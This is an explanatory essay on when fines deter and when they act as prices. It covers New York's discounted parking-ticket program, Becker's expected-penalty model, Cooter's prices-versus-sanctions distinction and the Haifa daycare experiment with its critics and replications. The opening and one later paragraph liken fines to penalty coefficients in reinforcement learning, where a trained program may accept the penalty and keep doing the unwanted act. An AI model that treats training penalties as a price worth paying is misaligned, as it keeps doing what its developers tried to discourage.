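# Fines treated as prices: when a penalty deters and when it becomes a cost to be paid

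## How a penalty can work as a price

A fine is money that an authority takes from someone who breaks a rule. It is one kind of penalty, meaning a loss imposed to discourage an act. Another kind is the points a programmer deducts from a piece of software's score when it does something unwanted in training. Whoever sets a penalty usually hopes it will stop the act, but often the person, company or program incurs the penalty and carries on. Economists and legal scholars have a fairly well developed account of when to expect this.

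In Midtown Manhattan, New York City forbids double parking from 7am to 7pm every day but Sunday, and a ticket costs $115. Delivery drivers double-park anyway, because parcels still have to reach the office towers. Companies that collect many tickets can join the city's Stipulated Fine Program. They give up the right to a hearing and pay a preset amount for each ticket, usually below its face value. According to the New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025), 1,994 companies took part in the year to June 2025. Their vehicles had 729,267 violations with a face value of $67.9 million. The companies paid $52.8 million, about 99% of what they owed after the discounts.

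A spokeswoman for the parcel carrier UPS openly called parking tickets the "cost of doing business in New York" in The New York Sun's *Get a $115 Fine, Pay Only $98*, written in the program's early years. In 2019, UPS paid about $23 million for 348,890 violations, or roughly $66 each, according to FreightWaves' *New York City hit UPS with $23M in parking fines in 2019*.

The New York City Department of Finance sets the discount for each type of ticket based on how often companies outside the program lose when they contest it. In Midtown, few challenges succeed, and the average preset charge for double parking is about $100. Elsewhere, a commercial vehicle may double-park briefly if there is no space within 100 feet, so challenges often succeed, and the average charge is about $73. The department still used this method in its 2026 proposal to amend the program's rules. A company in the program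 therefore pays the average result of contesting a ticket instead of taking its chances on each one.

### Becker's calculation

That average is close to what economists call the expected penalty: the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. (Close, because the preset charge allows only for the chance that a ticket will fail at a hearing. A driver may also get no ticket at all, so the expected penalty for one act of double parking is lower still.)

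The economist Gary Becker made the expected penalty central to the study of law enforcement in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. For someone who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, this reduces to a short rule. If the gain is g, the probability of punishment is p and the fine is f, the person offends when

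g > p × f.

A $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction will deter anyone who stands to gain less than $100, and nobody who stands to gain more.

How well a fine deters also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Halving the probability of a fine and doubling its size leaves the expected penalty unchanged, but the rarer, larger fine deters cautious offenders more and those who enjoy risk less. Becker cited studies of seven felonies in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment. In the model, that pattern means offenders on balance like risk.

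Becker also argued that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could push p close to 1 and set f above the gain, and offences would nearly disappear. But police and courts cost money, whereas a fine only transfers money from the offender to the state. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, the cheapest way to reach a given expected penalty is therefore to catch very few people and fine them enormously, provided they can pay.

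### A firm and a limit

The rule so far treats an offence as something one either commits or doesn't. But companies usually choose how much of it to commit, and a worked example helps explain that choice.

Suppose a firm earns 10x − x²/2 from x units of some activity. At any level x, a small increase is worth 10 − x per unit, so each further unit brings in less than the one before. With no rule, the firm would go on until x = 10 and earn 50. If a regulator sets a limit of 4, a firm that obeys earns 32. The shadow price of the limit is the value per unit of a small violation to a firm exactly at the limit, which here is 10 − 4 = 6.

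Suppose the regulator catches every violation and charges 4 for each unit above the limit. The fifth unit brings in 5.5 and the sixth 4.5, so the firm produces both and pays the charge. The seventh would bring in only 3.5, less than the charge, so the firm stops at x = 6. It earns 42, pays a fine of 8 and keeps 34, which is 2 more than it would have had by complying.

Other rates give other results:

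| Fine per unit of excess | Activity chosen | Total fine | What the firm keeps | Advantage over complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 36.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 34 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 32.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 or more | 4 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The firm complies once the rate reaches the shadow price. A lower rate still reduces the violation, even though the firm chooses to pay the fine. At a rate of 4, for example, it exceeds the limit by 2 units, compared with 6 if there were no fine. It is hard to judge a fine by the money it raises. Rates of 2 and 4 both raise 8, though the violation is twice as large at the lower rate, and a rate that achieves full compliance raises nothing.

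The penalty coefficient in reinforcement learning is a direct counterpart to this rate. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and the coefficient sets how much reward the program loses for each unit of violation.

If the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the firm divides every rate by four. It treats a nominal rate of 4 as a rate of 1 and chooses x = 9. Bringing the firm back to the limit takes an effective rate of 6, so the nominal rate has to be 24.

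In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (1999), the legal economist Robert Cooter used the same arithmetic to set damages. In his example, the community expects people to spend $100 on a precaution that lowers the chance of a child's accidental death by one in 10,000. A self-interested company will spend the $100 only if the death would cost it at least $100 ÷ 0.0001, or $1 million. This figure is the cost of complying divided by the probability that failing to comply leads to damages, not an estimate of what a child's life is worth.

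Besides incurring a fine, in practice any violation, however small, may damage the firm's reputation, bring a lawsuit or put its licence at risk. These further losses are the fixed cost of violation. At a rate of 4 the firm gains only 2 by breaking the limit, so a fixed cost above 2 makes it comply, even though the rate is below the shadow price. Two firms with the same technology and the same fine can therefore behave differently if one has more to lose from being known as a violator. Some US carmakers paid the fuel economy penalty they all faced, while others complied.

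How large the fixed cost has to be depends heavily on the rest of the scheme. If the regulator catches a quarter of violations and fines them at a rate of 4, the firm expects to gain 12.5 by breaking the limit. If the firm also loses reputation only when it is caught, that loss would have to exceed 50 to outweigh the expected gain.

### Prices and sanctions

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, complained that lawyers tend to see law as a set of commands backed by threats, while economists tend to see it as a list of official prices, and that each group misses what the other has noticed. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article published in the magazine *Regulation*, defines a price as money charged for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. Paying a fine for fraud, unlike paying a price, therefore doesn't mean the person was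 entitled to do what they did.

Cooter expected people to respond differently to prices and sanctions. A price rises gradually, so a buyer who wants slightly more pays slightly more, and some buyers are always close to changing their minds. Under a typical sanction, the penalty jumps at the legal limit, and even a slight violation exposes the offender to all of it. Because that jump is more than enough to deter most people, few of them are weighing up whether to cross the limit. A moderate change in the size of the sanction therefore has little effect on what they do, although moving the limit has a considerable effect.

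The firm behaves this way. With a rate of 4 and no fixed cost, raising the rate to 5 moves it from x = 6 to x = 5. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 instead leaves it at x = 6 and halves its bill. With a fixed cost of 3, the firm complies, so raising the rate from 4 to 5 has no effect, while raising the limit from 4 to 5 moves the firm from x = 4 to x = 5. But if the regulator tightens the limit from 4 to 3 and keeps the same penalty, the activity increases to x = 6, because the gain from violating rises to 4.5, which is more than the fixed cost.

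It is not always obvious whether a law has created a price or a sanction. Under Cooter's test, a price varies with the harm done and ignores the actor's state of mind, whereas a sanction usually depends on the state of mind and need not follow the harm. A New York parking ticket resembles a price in that it costs the same whatever the driver intended, but differs from one in that it also costs the same whether the truck held up one cyclist or a whole avenue. It is legally a sanction, but it works much like a price for a company that has signed up to a preset charge and expects nothing worse to follow.

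### When paying is the intended result

Paying the penalty is not a failure in itself. Suppose each unit above 4 does harm worth 4 to other people. When the firm goes from 4 units to 6, it gains 10 and does harm worth 8, so a surplus of 2 would remain even if it fully compensated them. For this reason, economists since Arthur Pigou in the early twentieth century have recommended taxes equal to the harm. Such a tax makes the firm bear the cost of the damage and lets the firm, which knows its own business best, decide how much activity is still worthwhile. A government with this tax would be wrong to raise the rate to 6 to stop the excess.

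If the harm is 7 per unit, the same two units cause 14 in damage for a gain of 10, so a rate of 4 is too low. A tax of 7 would keep the firm at or below the limit without a ban.

To price an activity, the authority needs to know the harm it causes, but to stop it, the authority needs to know the violator's gain, because the penalty has to leave the violator worse off whatever the harm. Cooter gave two reasons to stop an act rather than charge for it. The first is that some transactions belong in a market. If the law let people take a stranger's golf clubs and pay compensation, courts would have to guess at prices that a shop could have settled. The second is that some harms have no price, such as the death of a child, for which no payment could make a parent indifferent. The 1984 article recommended a sanction where officials know the right level of behaviour but cannot measure the harm in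 each case, and a price where they can measure the harm but do not know the right level.

### What the calculation leaves out

Many people obey rules that they would gain by breaking. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) denied that his approach assumes people act only from selfishness or gain. His 1968 model includes moral motives in a catch-all variable, alongside such things as income from legal work, but it does not allow for the fine itself changing that variable. Suppose the firm's managers dislike breaking the law so much that they would give up 20 to avoid it. With no fine, breaking the limit would gain them only 18, so they comply. The regulator then introduces a fine of 4 per unit, and the managers come to feel that paying it settles the matter. Their dislike of violating shrinks to 1, which is less than the 2 they would gain after paying the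 fine, so the fine leads them to break the limit and move to x = 6. Economists call this crowding out, and it is the usual explanation for the result of an experiment at daycare centres in Haifa, where parents came late more often after the centres began to fine them.

Uncertainty about worse consequences makes a fine work less like a price. Offenders can only weigh a fine against their gain if they know its size and the probability of having to pay it, and they seldom know either. Becker conceded in a footnote that both may depend on the judge, jury and prosecutor the offender happens to get. Cooter reported that American juries had awarded punitive damages, the extra sums meant to punish a defendant, ranging from 0.1 to 410,000 times the compensation. For the firm that gains 2 by paying, a 1% chance of an unexpected loss of 200 cancels the advantage. This is one reason to be wary of schemes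 like New York's, since a company that knows in advance what every ticket will cost has little to fear from getting another.

People also use a penalty to judge the rule behind it. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who cares about the law only because it may punish him, and Becker's simplest offender is much the same. The economist Rasmusen, writing on expressive law, contrasted the bad man with a good man, who looks to the law to learn what is right and what others will do. Cooter (2000), in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, also counted expression as an effect of law separate from deterrence. People like the good man may take a low or discounted fine as a sign that the offence is minor.

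New York City seems to recognise this, because its program gives no discount on 21 types of violation that the city considers safety-oriented, including blocking a fire hydrant or a bike lane. Ordinary double parking is not on that list, though Eric Adams, who later became mayor, thought it should have been. In 2018 remarks that appear in Streetsblog NYC's *A Fine Mess* (2024), he called double parking the top cause of accidents and congestion and wanted the city to scrap the program.

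## The Haifa daycare experiment

If a fine is only an extra cost, as in Becker's rule, introducing one should never make an act more common. In 1998 the economists Gneezy and Rustichini tested this by fining parents who collected their children late from a group of daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, and late pickups roughly doubled. Their experiment, reported in *A Fine is a Price* (2000), has become the standard example of a fine that backfires.

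Uri Gneezy got the idea for the experiment from his own behaviour, he later told the Business Group on Health's podcast. He had two small daughters in a daycare centre near Tel Aviv and used to drive "like crazy" to reach it by four o'clock. Then the principal announced a charge of about $3 for coming more than ten minutes late. The next time he was stuck in traffic, he didn't hurry, because $3 wasn't worth risking his life for.

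### A fine of ten shekels

Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini recruited private daycare centres in one part of Haifa and reported results for ten of them, from January to June 1998. Each centre had between 28 and 37 children, aged one to four. Parents signed a contract at the start of the year that gave the opening hours as 7:30 to 16:00 but did not specify what would happen if they came late. When they did, a teacher waited with the child. Teachers took turns and knew when they accepted the job that this was part of it. The owner, who also managed the centre, left at 13:00, so late parents did not keep her waiting.

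For the first four weeks the researchers only recorded how often parents were late. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice on the board that parents read every day. Anyone who collected a child after 16:10 would pay 10 new Israeli shekels (NIS 10, or about $2.70) per child. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill and kept the money, and the teacher who stayed behind got nothing extra. At the start of week 17 another notice cancelled the fine without giving a reason. If parents asked, the owner said the fine had been a trial and the results were under review. The other four centres served as controls and never had a fine.

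The NIS 10 fine was small next to the monthly fee of NIS 1,400 and the NIS 75 fine for illegal parking in Israel. But it usually cost parents at least as much as a babysitter would have for the same time. Babysitters earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, and parents rarely arrived after 16:30, so the fine covered at most about half an hour, for which a babysitter would have charged NIS 7.50 to 10. Late parents could also be sure that the centre would notice, since a teacher had to sit with their child, so the expected penalty was the full NIS 10. This was unusual. Most of the fines that Gneezy and Rustichini mentioned for comparison were much larger but weakly enforced, and in practice nobody enforced the NIS 360 fine for leaving a dog's droppings on the street.

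The fine was also a flat NIS 10 for any delay over ten minutes, with no charge for shorter delays. The jump from zero to NIS 10 is typical of what Cooter called a sanction, but because the fine rose no further, it gave a parent who had already missed 16:10 no reason to hurry. The researchers counted late pickups but not how late each one was, so it isn't known whether parents came later as well as more often.

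### What happened to lateness

The paper gives averages for each centre, from which one can work out averages for the two groups:

| Late pickups per centre per week | Fined centres | Control centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first four weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.25 |

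Late pickups rose by at least 70% in each of the six fined centres. In the control group, they fell slightly in three centres and rose slightly in the fourth.

The increase took about a month. In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late pickups, fewer than in any week before it. Deterrence probably didn't cause this dip, because the control centres had a similar one that week. Over the next four weeks, the average in the fined centres climbed to 11.3, 14.2, 17.2 and 20.2. From week 9 to week 16 it was 18.5, almost the same as after the fine ended, so cancelling the fine made hardly any difference. The average in the table rises from 16.4 during the fine to 18.7 afterwards because the first figure includes the early weeks, when lateness was still climbing.

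Even so, most parents were on time on most days. If all 202 children at the six centres attended five days a week, about 5% of pickups were late before the fine and about 10% while it was in force. At NIS 10 for each late pickup, the fines averaged about NIS 21 a month per child, or 1.5% of the monthly fee.

Gneezy and Rustichini used an analysis of variance to test whether the differences in their results were larger than chance would produce. Before the fine, the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.44, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 44% of the time). The control centres did not change significantly over the 20 weeks either (p = 0.44). In the fined centres, the first four weeks differed significantly from every later four-week block (p ≤ 0.0002). The last four weeks of the fine and the four weeks after it did not differ significantly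 (p = 0.47).

One weakness of these tests is that they treat each week at a centre as a separate observation, though the researchers assigned the fine to whole centres and had only ten. A cruder check avoids this problem by comparing whole centres. Between the first four weeks and the period of the fine, lateness increased more in each of the six fined centres than in any of the four control centres. If the fine had no effect, picking six centres at random would produce this split only once in 210 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation, assuming the records are sound.

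### What the fine gave away

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. In one, parents are rational and selfish, and they come late more often because they learn something about the owner from the fine.

The contract was incomplete because it didn't specify the consequences of lateness. Parents could see that being late occasionally brought no trouble, but they didn't know whether the owner would tolerate habitual lateness or expel the child. That uncertainty led them to limit how often they were late. When the notice went up, it listed a charge of NIS 10 and no other penalty, so parents now had reason to think that this was the worst she would do.

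A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse the effect of a fine. Suppose one more late pickup is worth NIS 15 to a parent, and losing the daycare place would cost the family NIS 3,000. If the parent thinks being late again carries a 1% chance of expulsion, the expected loss is NIS 30, so the parent hurries. After the notice, the parent puts that chance at zero. Being late now costs only the NIS 10 fine, which is less than it is worth, so the parent stops hurrying. When the owner cancels the fine, the cost falls to zero because the fear of expulsion doesn't return. If the parent had still feared expulsion, the fine would have raised the expected cost to NIS 40 and worked as intended.

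Gneezy and Rustichini turned the idea into a game that repeats indefinitely. Half of all owners are severe and can expel a child. The rest are mild and can only charge a fine, f, which is less than v, the value of lateness to a parent. Either type can also do nothing, and taking action costs her something to set up. Parents don't know which type they face. In the equilibrium that Gneezy and Rustichini described, each player does the best they can given what the others do:

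1. Parents limit their lateness to a level d*, at which it is just not worth an owner's while to act. Both types of owner do nothing.
2. If a parent goes beyond d*, a severe owner expels the child. She would lose by holding back, because parents would take her for a mild owner and come late even more.
3. A mild owner cannot expel anyone, so she introduces the fine to recover some of her costs. That shows parents which type she is. Since v > f, they then come as late as they like.
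4. If she later withdraws the fine, parents still know that she is mild, so they don't change their behaviour.

The game therefore predicts low lateness at first, an increase when the owner introduces a fine, and no decrease when the owner removes it, which is the pattern in Haifa. The gradual rise in lateness also fits, if parents were testing the owner a little at a time and finding that nothing worse than the fine followed.

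In this equilibrium, an owner has a reason to introduce a fine only if parents have already overstepped. A mild owner benefits when parents can't easily tell her from a severe one, and introducing a fine shows that she is mild. In Haifa, the researchers acknowledged that they had decided on the fine themselves, so parents drew a conclusion about the owner from a choice she hadn't made. The explanation also depends on the contract being incomplete. If parents had known from the start exactly what the penalty for lateness would be, a harsher penalty could not have made them come late more often.

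It's less clear that parents worried about expulsion. The paper has no evidence on what they believed, before or after the notice. A fine also doesn't rule out harsher treatment for a parent who is late every day. Parents had to infer that none would follow, first from the owner's silence about it and then from several weeks in which nothing happened beyond the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that lateness may be self-reinforcing. A teacher who is already waiting with one child loses little by waiting with two, so a parent who expects others to be late has less reason to rush. A centre could then settle at either a low or a high level of lateness, and the fine may have pushed the six centres from the low level to the high one. This would explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, but not why the fine raised it.

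### Buying the teacher's time

The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw coming late. Before the fine, they may have seen the teacher as a kind person helping them out after hours, and felt that they shouldn't take advantage of her. The fine put a price on that help. Care at 16:20 now seemed much like care at 15:20, and parents could buy as much of it as they wanted without feeling guilty. This is the crowding out described earlier, and the paper's title points to this explanation.

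Gneezy and Rustichini needed three social norms to explain all their results. One is that people accept free help with restraint but buy as much of a paid service as suits them. The notice called the payment a fine, not a fee, so parents must also have believed that "a fine is a price". Together, these two norms explain why lateness was low at first and then rose.

The first two norms don't explain why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks, after the fine was removed. The teacher was again waiting for no extra charge, so parents should have gone back to using her time with restraint. Gneezy and Rustichini thought it implausible that parents needed more than four weeks to readjust, since lateness had taken only a few weeks to double. They therefore added a third norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". On this account, parents had learned to think of the extra time as something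 they could buy, and they kept thinking of it that way when its price fell to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts "may not look optimal".

They had evidence for part of this from another experiment, in which they paid people NIS 60 to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some were promised a further NIS 0.10 for each correct answer, others NIS 1 or NIS 3, and one group was told nothing about extra money. The people offered NIS 0.10 did worse than every other group, including the one offered nothing extra. Evidently a tiny payment can have a different effect from no payment, which supports the idea that mentioning money changes how people see a task. The experiment didn't test the third norm, however, because no group had a payment that was later taken away.

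The owner kept the fines, which is hard to reconcile with the norm explanation. The teacher was still giving up her time unpaid, so a parent who felt bad about imposing on her had as much reason to feel bad as before. Perhaps parents assumed that she got a share. Gneezy and Rustichini's preliminary draft of *A Fine is a Price* (1998) considered and rejected this explanation. Parents who asked learned that the teachers were paid no more than before, and nobody could have thought that the teachers were still getting a share once the fine had ended. Parents may have felt that, having paid the fine, they owed the centre nothing more, regardless of who kept the money.

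Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation. Both fit the pattern of lateness, which started low, rose after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it was removed, although the incomplete contract explanation needs fewer assumptions. If the fine reassured parents that nothing worse would happen, a daycare owner could have prevented the rise by adding to the notice that a child might lose its place if the parents were repeatedly late. If the fine turned a favour into a purchase, that warning might still frighten parents into coming on time, but it would not restore their earlier voluntary restraint.

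In the podcast, Gneezy gave an account that lies between the two. He said that people also infer from an incentive how important something is, so a fine of NIS 10, like a discounted parking ticket in New York, may suggest that the offence is minor. As in the incomplete-contract explanation, parents learn something from the fine, but here they learn how much their lateness bothers the centre rather than what the owner might do to them. The amount of the fine then has a separate effect, because parents would infer from a high fine that lateness was worse than they had thought.

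Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that a "large enough" charge would eventually reduce lateness, and they did not claim that every fine would have the effect they found. Their game only works if the fine is smaller than the value of being late. They pointed out that many American daycare centres announce at the start of the year a large late fee that grows with the length of the delay. Parents there seemed to be late less often, though this was a casual observation, not a measurement. Their remarks suggest that lateness jumps when a small fine is introduced, then falls as the fine gets larger. The Haifa study tested only one amount, so it supports the initial increase but doesn't show how large a fine would have to be to reverse it.

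### Doubts about the data

Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli game theorist, did not believe the experiment could have happened as described. In his experience, Israel rarely enforces its rules, and he wanted to know how anyone had collected the data. In *Discussion of “Behavioral Economics”*, a 2006 essay, he reported that there was "no attempt to control the accuracy of the RA's [research assistants'] records" and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the main passages in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*.

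Rubinstein complained more broadly that behavioural economists welcome surprising results without checking them. He quoted a description of the study by Colin Camerer, a leading behavioural economist, in which a single centre charged parents for each minute they were late. In fact, six centres imposed fines, and the fine was flat. Rubinstein put some of the blame on the journal's referees and some on himself, because he had known about the problem and had not written a comment.

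Random mistakes in the records would tend to blur the difference between fined and control centres, so they are unlikely to have created it. It would be worse if staff noted late pickups more carefully once money depended on them, because the count could then rise while parents behaved as before. But Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that centres commonly took down the names of late parents anyway, and the count stayed high after the fine ended, when staff no longer had that reason to take extra care. These are only arguments about what is likely, and nobody outside the project has checked the 1998 records.

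Nick Brown, a researcher known for finding errors in published psychology, raised more doubts in a message that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024). (The bestseller *Freakonomics* opens its first chapter with the daycare study.) According to Brown, Gneezy and Rustichini promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the centres' staff and then lost the list of names. Brown also found it suspicious that the number of children at each centre seemed to stay the same for 20 weeks, with no arrivals, departures or days off sick. One of Gelman's readers replied that the paper gives only one number of children per centre, which may just be the number enrolled. That seems right, and it would mean that the paper left out detail, not that its numbers are false.

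The 1998 draft covers 11 centres, seven of them with a fine, whereas the published paper covers ten, six of them with a fine. The omitted centre had 35 children, and its late pickups barely changed when the fine was introduced, averaging 6.25 a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. In the published version, Gneezy and Rustichini explained that they had started with 12 centres and left out two because the recordings were incomplete. In the draft, they said that only one of the 12 had incomplete recordings, and they gave averages for the omitted centre in every period. They may have found gaps in that centre's records later, but leaving it out made the result look more uniform than it was.

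Including the seventh centre doesn't change the conclusion. The average in the fined centres rises from 7.75 late pickups a week before the fine to 14.9 during it and 16.75 after it. The split between fined and control centres is no longer perfect, because lateness increased more in one control centre than in the seventh fined one. Even so, a random choice of centres would produce a split at least that clear only about once in 165 tries.

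### The second study

Gneezy and Rustichini responded to Rubinstein by repeating the experiment, and reported the results in a short note, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). The new study lasted 18 weeks and again used ten centres, four of them controls, and a fine of NIS 10. The fine applied in weeks 5 to 15, although one sentence in the note gives week 4 as the start. At Rubinstein's suggestion, they got the managers' permission for him to phone and ask about the study, but they didn't report whether he did. One of the two researchers also spoke to some randomly chosen parents, who confirmed that the centres collected the fines at the end of the month.

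According to the note, the fine came from a private organisation to which all the centres belonged. It advised managers to charge either nothing or NIS 10 for lateness. This makes the experiment more realistic, but it's a slight problem for the incomplete-contract explanation. A parent who knew about the advice would already have expected no penalty worse than NIS 10, and would have learned little when the fine was introduced.

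The results were much the same as in 1998. Lateness stayed flat in the control centres but increased in the centres with a fine (p < 0.00001), where it did not drop when the fine ended. Unlike in 1998, it was significantly higher after the fine than during it (p = 0.0045). Parents may now have treated lateness as something to buy, and bought more of it when it became free. Alternatively, the early weeks of the fine, when lateness may still have been rising as it was in the first study, may have lowered the average for the fine period. Gneezy and Rustichini cautioned that their tests were not entirely suitable for such data.

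This time they also recorded how often each family was late. Families who were often late before the fine tended to be late during and after it too, including in the control centres. In the centres with a fine, lateness increased most among the families who had already been late most often. So the fine mainly weakened whatever had been restraining the parents who found it hardest to be on time, or who minded being late least, rather than making punctual parents late. Both explanations fit this, because those parents had the most to gain, whether from learning that the owner was mild or from being able to buy extra time with a clear conscience.

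The second study only partly answers Rubinstein's criticism. It came from the same two researchers, and their note has three graphs and a few test results but no table of the data. They end it by promising a more detailed analysis, which doesn't seem to have been published. Other researchers have since tested the effect, including Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Their survey respondents said a fine would make them late less often.

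## Attempts to reproduce the daycare result

Metcalf and colleagues adapted the Haifa experiment into a story about a daycare centre. They recruited people through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked how they would behave as parents at the centre. Some respondents then read that the centre had introduced one of two fines, while others read that it had introduced a measure relying on social norms. Later in the story, the centre dropped the fine, as the centres in Haifa had.

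Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and they expected other parents to react the same way. When the fine was removed, their answers returned to their original level, whereas in Haifa lateness had stayed high. In a second survey, about declaring income for tax, a fine likewise made respondents less willing to under-report, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed.

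The surveys also asked respondents what had mattered to their decisions. Metcalf and colleagues didn't find that a fine changed worries about unstated consequences in the way the incomplete contract explanation predicts, and they found very little sign of crowding out. Respondents did react to the measure based on norms, so the questions were sensitive enough to pick up social motives.

Still, a survey of this kind mostly records what people expect fines to do, and nearly everyone expects fines to deter. As Metcalf and colleagues pointed out, Gneezy and Rustichini expected the same before their study. If parents react to fines in ways they don't foresee, asking them in advance is a poor way to find out. Respondents also don't face the pressures of a real pickup, such as being stuck in traffic or having to face the teacher.

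Another problem is that lateness in Haifa took weeks to build up, and a story that takes minutes to read can't reproduce that. Metcalf and colleagues conceded that a survey is not a field experiment. Their results are evidence against the idea that a fine immediately changes how most people think about an act, but weaker evidence against the increase in lateness that Gneezy and Rustichini recorded.

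### Breaking a contract in the laboratory

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2020), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, gave their subjects something real to lose. Each subject accepted a contract to carry out a task and received the payment for it straight away. Anyone who then broke the contract kept the money, but a partner had to do extra work as a result. The contract came in four versions:

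1. Breaking it cost the subject nothing.
2. The subject had to pay the partner a low fine, out of proportion to the extra work.
3. The subject had to pay the partner a fine in proportion to the extra work.
4. The subject had to pay a fine to the experimenter, and the partner got nothing.

On average, subjects kept the contract equally often in all three versions, although by Becker's rule they should have kept it more often in each version than in the one before. Kornhauser and colleagues had also measured each subject's social value orientation, meaning how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs as well as their own. When they split the sample by this measure, they found that pro-social subjects kept the contract less often when there was a fine and selfish subjects kept it more often, so the two changes cancelled out in the average.

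An average can easily hide opposite responses to a fine, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without a fine, 80% of pro-social people and 40% of selfish people keep the contract, and that with a fine, 65% and 55% do. In a group with equal numbers of each type, 60% keep the contract with or without the fine. If 70% of the group is pro-social, the fine lowers the overall rate from 68% to 62%. If only 30% is, the fine raises it from 52% to 58%. The same fine can therefore backfire in one place and deter in another, even though each type of person responds the same way in both.

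The fourth version tested why pro-social subjects slackened. In the second and third versions, the money went to the partner who had to do the extra work, so subjects could think of it as buying their way out of the contract. In the fourth, the experimenter took the money. Subjects still lost money by breaking the contract, but they could not easily see this as a purchase, because the partner was no better off for it. If pro-social subjects had slackened because the mere mention of money made them more calculating, or because they took a fine as a sign that the breach was minor, they should have slackened here too. Instead, their compliance recovered. Kornhauser and colleagues took this as causal evidence that people had been treating the fine as the price of an exchange.

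The incomplete contract explanation doesn't fit this experiment well either. The contract stated what a breach would cost, so subjects could learn little from the fine about how severe the other side might be.

The design doesn't fully exclude a simpler explanation for the result of the fourth version. A pro-social person wants the partner to do well, and a fine paid to the partner makes a breach less harmful. If the fine is proportional, the partner may end up hardly worse off. Such a person could reasonably decide that keeping the contract matters less, without seeing the obligation any differently. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having someone else compensate the partner, at no cost to the subject. If pro-social subjects slackened just as much, the cause would be their concern for the partner's payoff and not the feeling of having paid.

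It is also unclear which version the Haifa daycares most resemble. In the second and third versions, the partner did the extra work and received the fine, whereas in Haifa the teacher did the work and the owner kept the money.

### Who receives the money

Parents may be suspicious of an owner's reasons for charging fines if she keeps the money. In *The motive matters*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2024) tested whether such suspicions change behaviour. The punishment scheme in their experiment was in place before the player facing punishment acted. It could benefit the punisher in one condition and a third party in the other, but the outcomes for the player facing punishment were identical. In an earlier version of the paper, Nosenzo and colleagues reported that the self-serving scheme was more likely to backfire. Their explanation was that punishment normally signals other people's disapproval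 of the act, but this signal is harder to believe when the punisher stands to profit.

Xiao, in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, had already found evidence for that link. When enforcers could profit from punishing, people stopped taking punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm. This would explain the rise in late pickups in Haifa if parents saw the notice as a way of raising money, even if they concluded nothing about how severe the owner was.

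But *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment that points the other way. The expected fine deterred people more when the enforcement agents kept the money than when it went to society at large. The probability of detection was the same in both cases, so offenders had the same amount to lose. Perhaps people hate enriching whoever catches them, or perhaps they mind a fine less when it does some good, much as Kornhauser's pro-social subjects may have minded a breach less when their partner got the money. Becker's rule considers only what the offender pays, so it can't account for either effect.

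The timing of a charge can also matter. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, gave online participants the chance to take money from another person. Taking was free in some rounds. In others, one group was charged a fixed fee before taking anything, and another was charged a fine of the same amount afterwards. All real payments happened at the end of the experiment, so only the presentation differed.

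A fixed penalty can make people take more even if their concern for others hasn't changed. Suppose the taker starts with 200 points and the other person with 800. Each point taken beyond an even split adds one to the taker's total but two to the gap between them. Someone who would give up more than half a point to shrink the gap by one therefore stops at the even split, taking 300 so that both have 500. With a penalty of 100 points, the same person takes 350, and both end up with 450. The extra 50 looks like crowding out, but it only splits the penalty evenly between the two people. Teixeira therefore compared each penalty round with a free round in which the taker started with 100 points less. In this example, the free round would start at 100 and 800, and the same person would again take 350.

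Even after that correction, people who took money took more of it when there was a penalty, but they took money less often. For the fine, these effects roughly cancelled out, and the total taken did not change significantly. The fee reduced the total because it put more people off taking anything. Participants also expected fewer people to take money when there was a penalty, but thought it more appropriate for those who did to take a lot.

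That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a penalty backfires because it looks like a price. A fee paid in advance for permission looks more like a price than a fine does, yet it worked better, and the crowding out among those who took money was about the same for both. The money also did not go to the person who lost out, so nobody could feel that they had compensated the victim. The exchange that Kornhauser and colleagues identified is probably one of several ways that crowding out happens.

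### Speeding tickets, late fees and hospital beds

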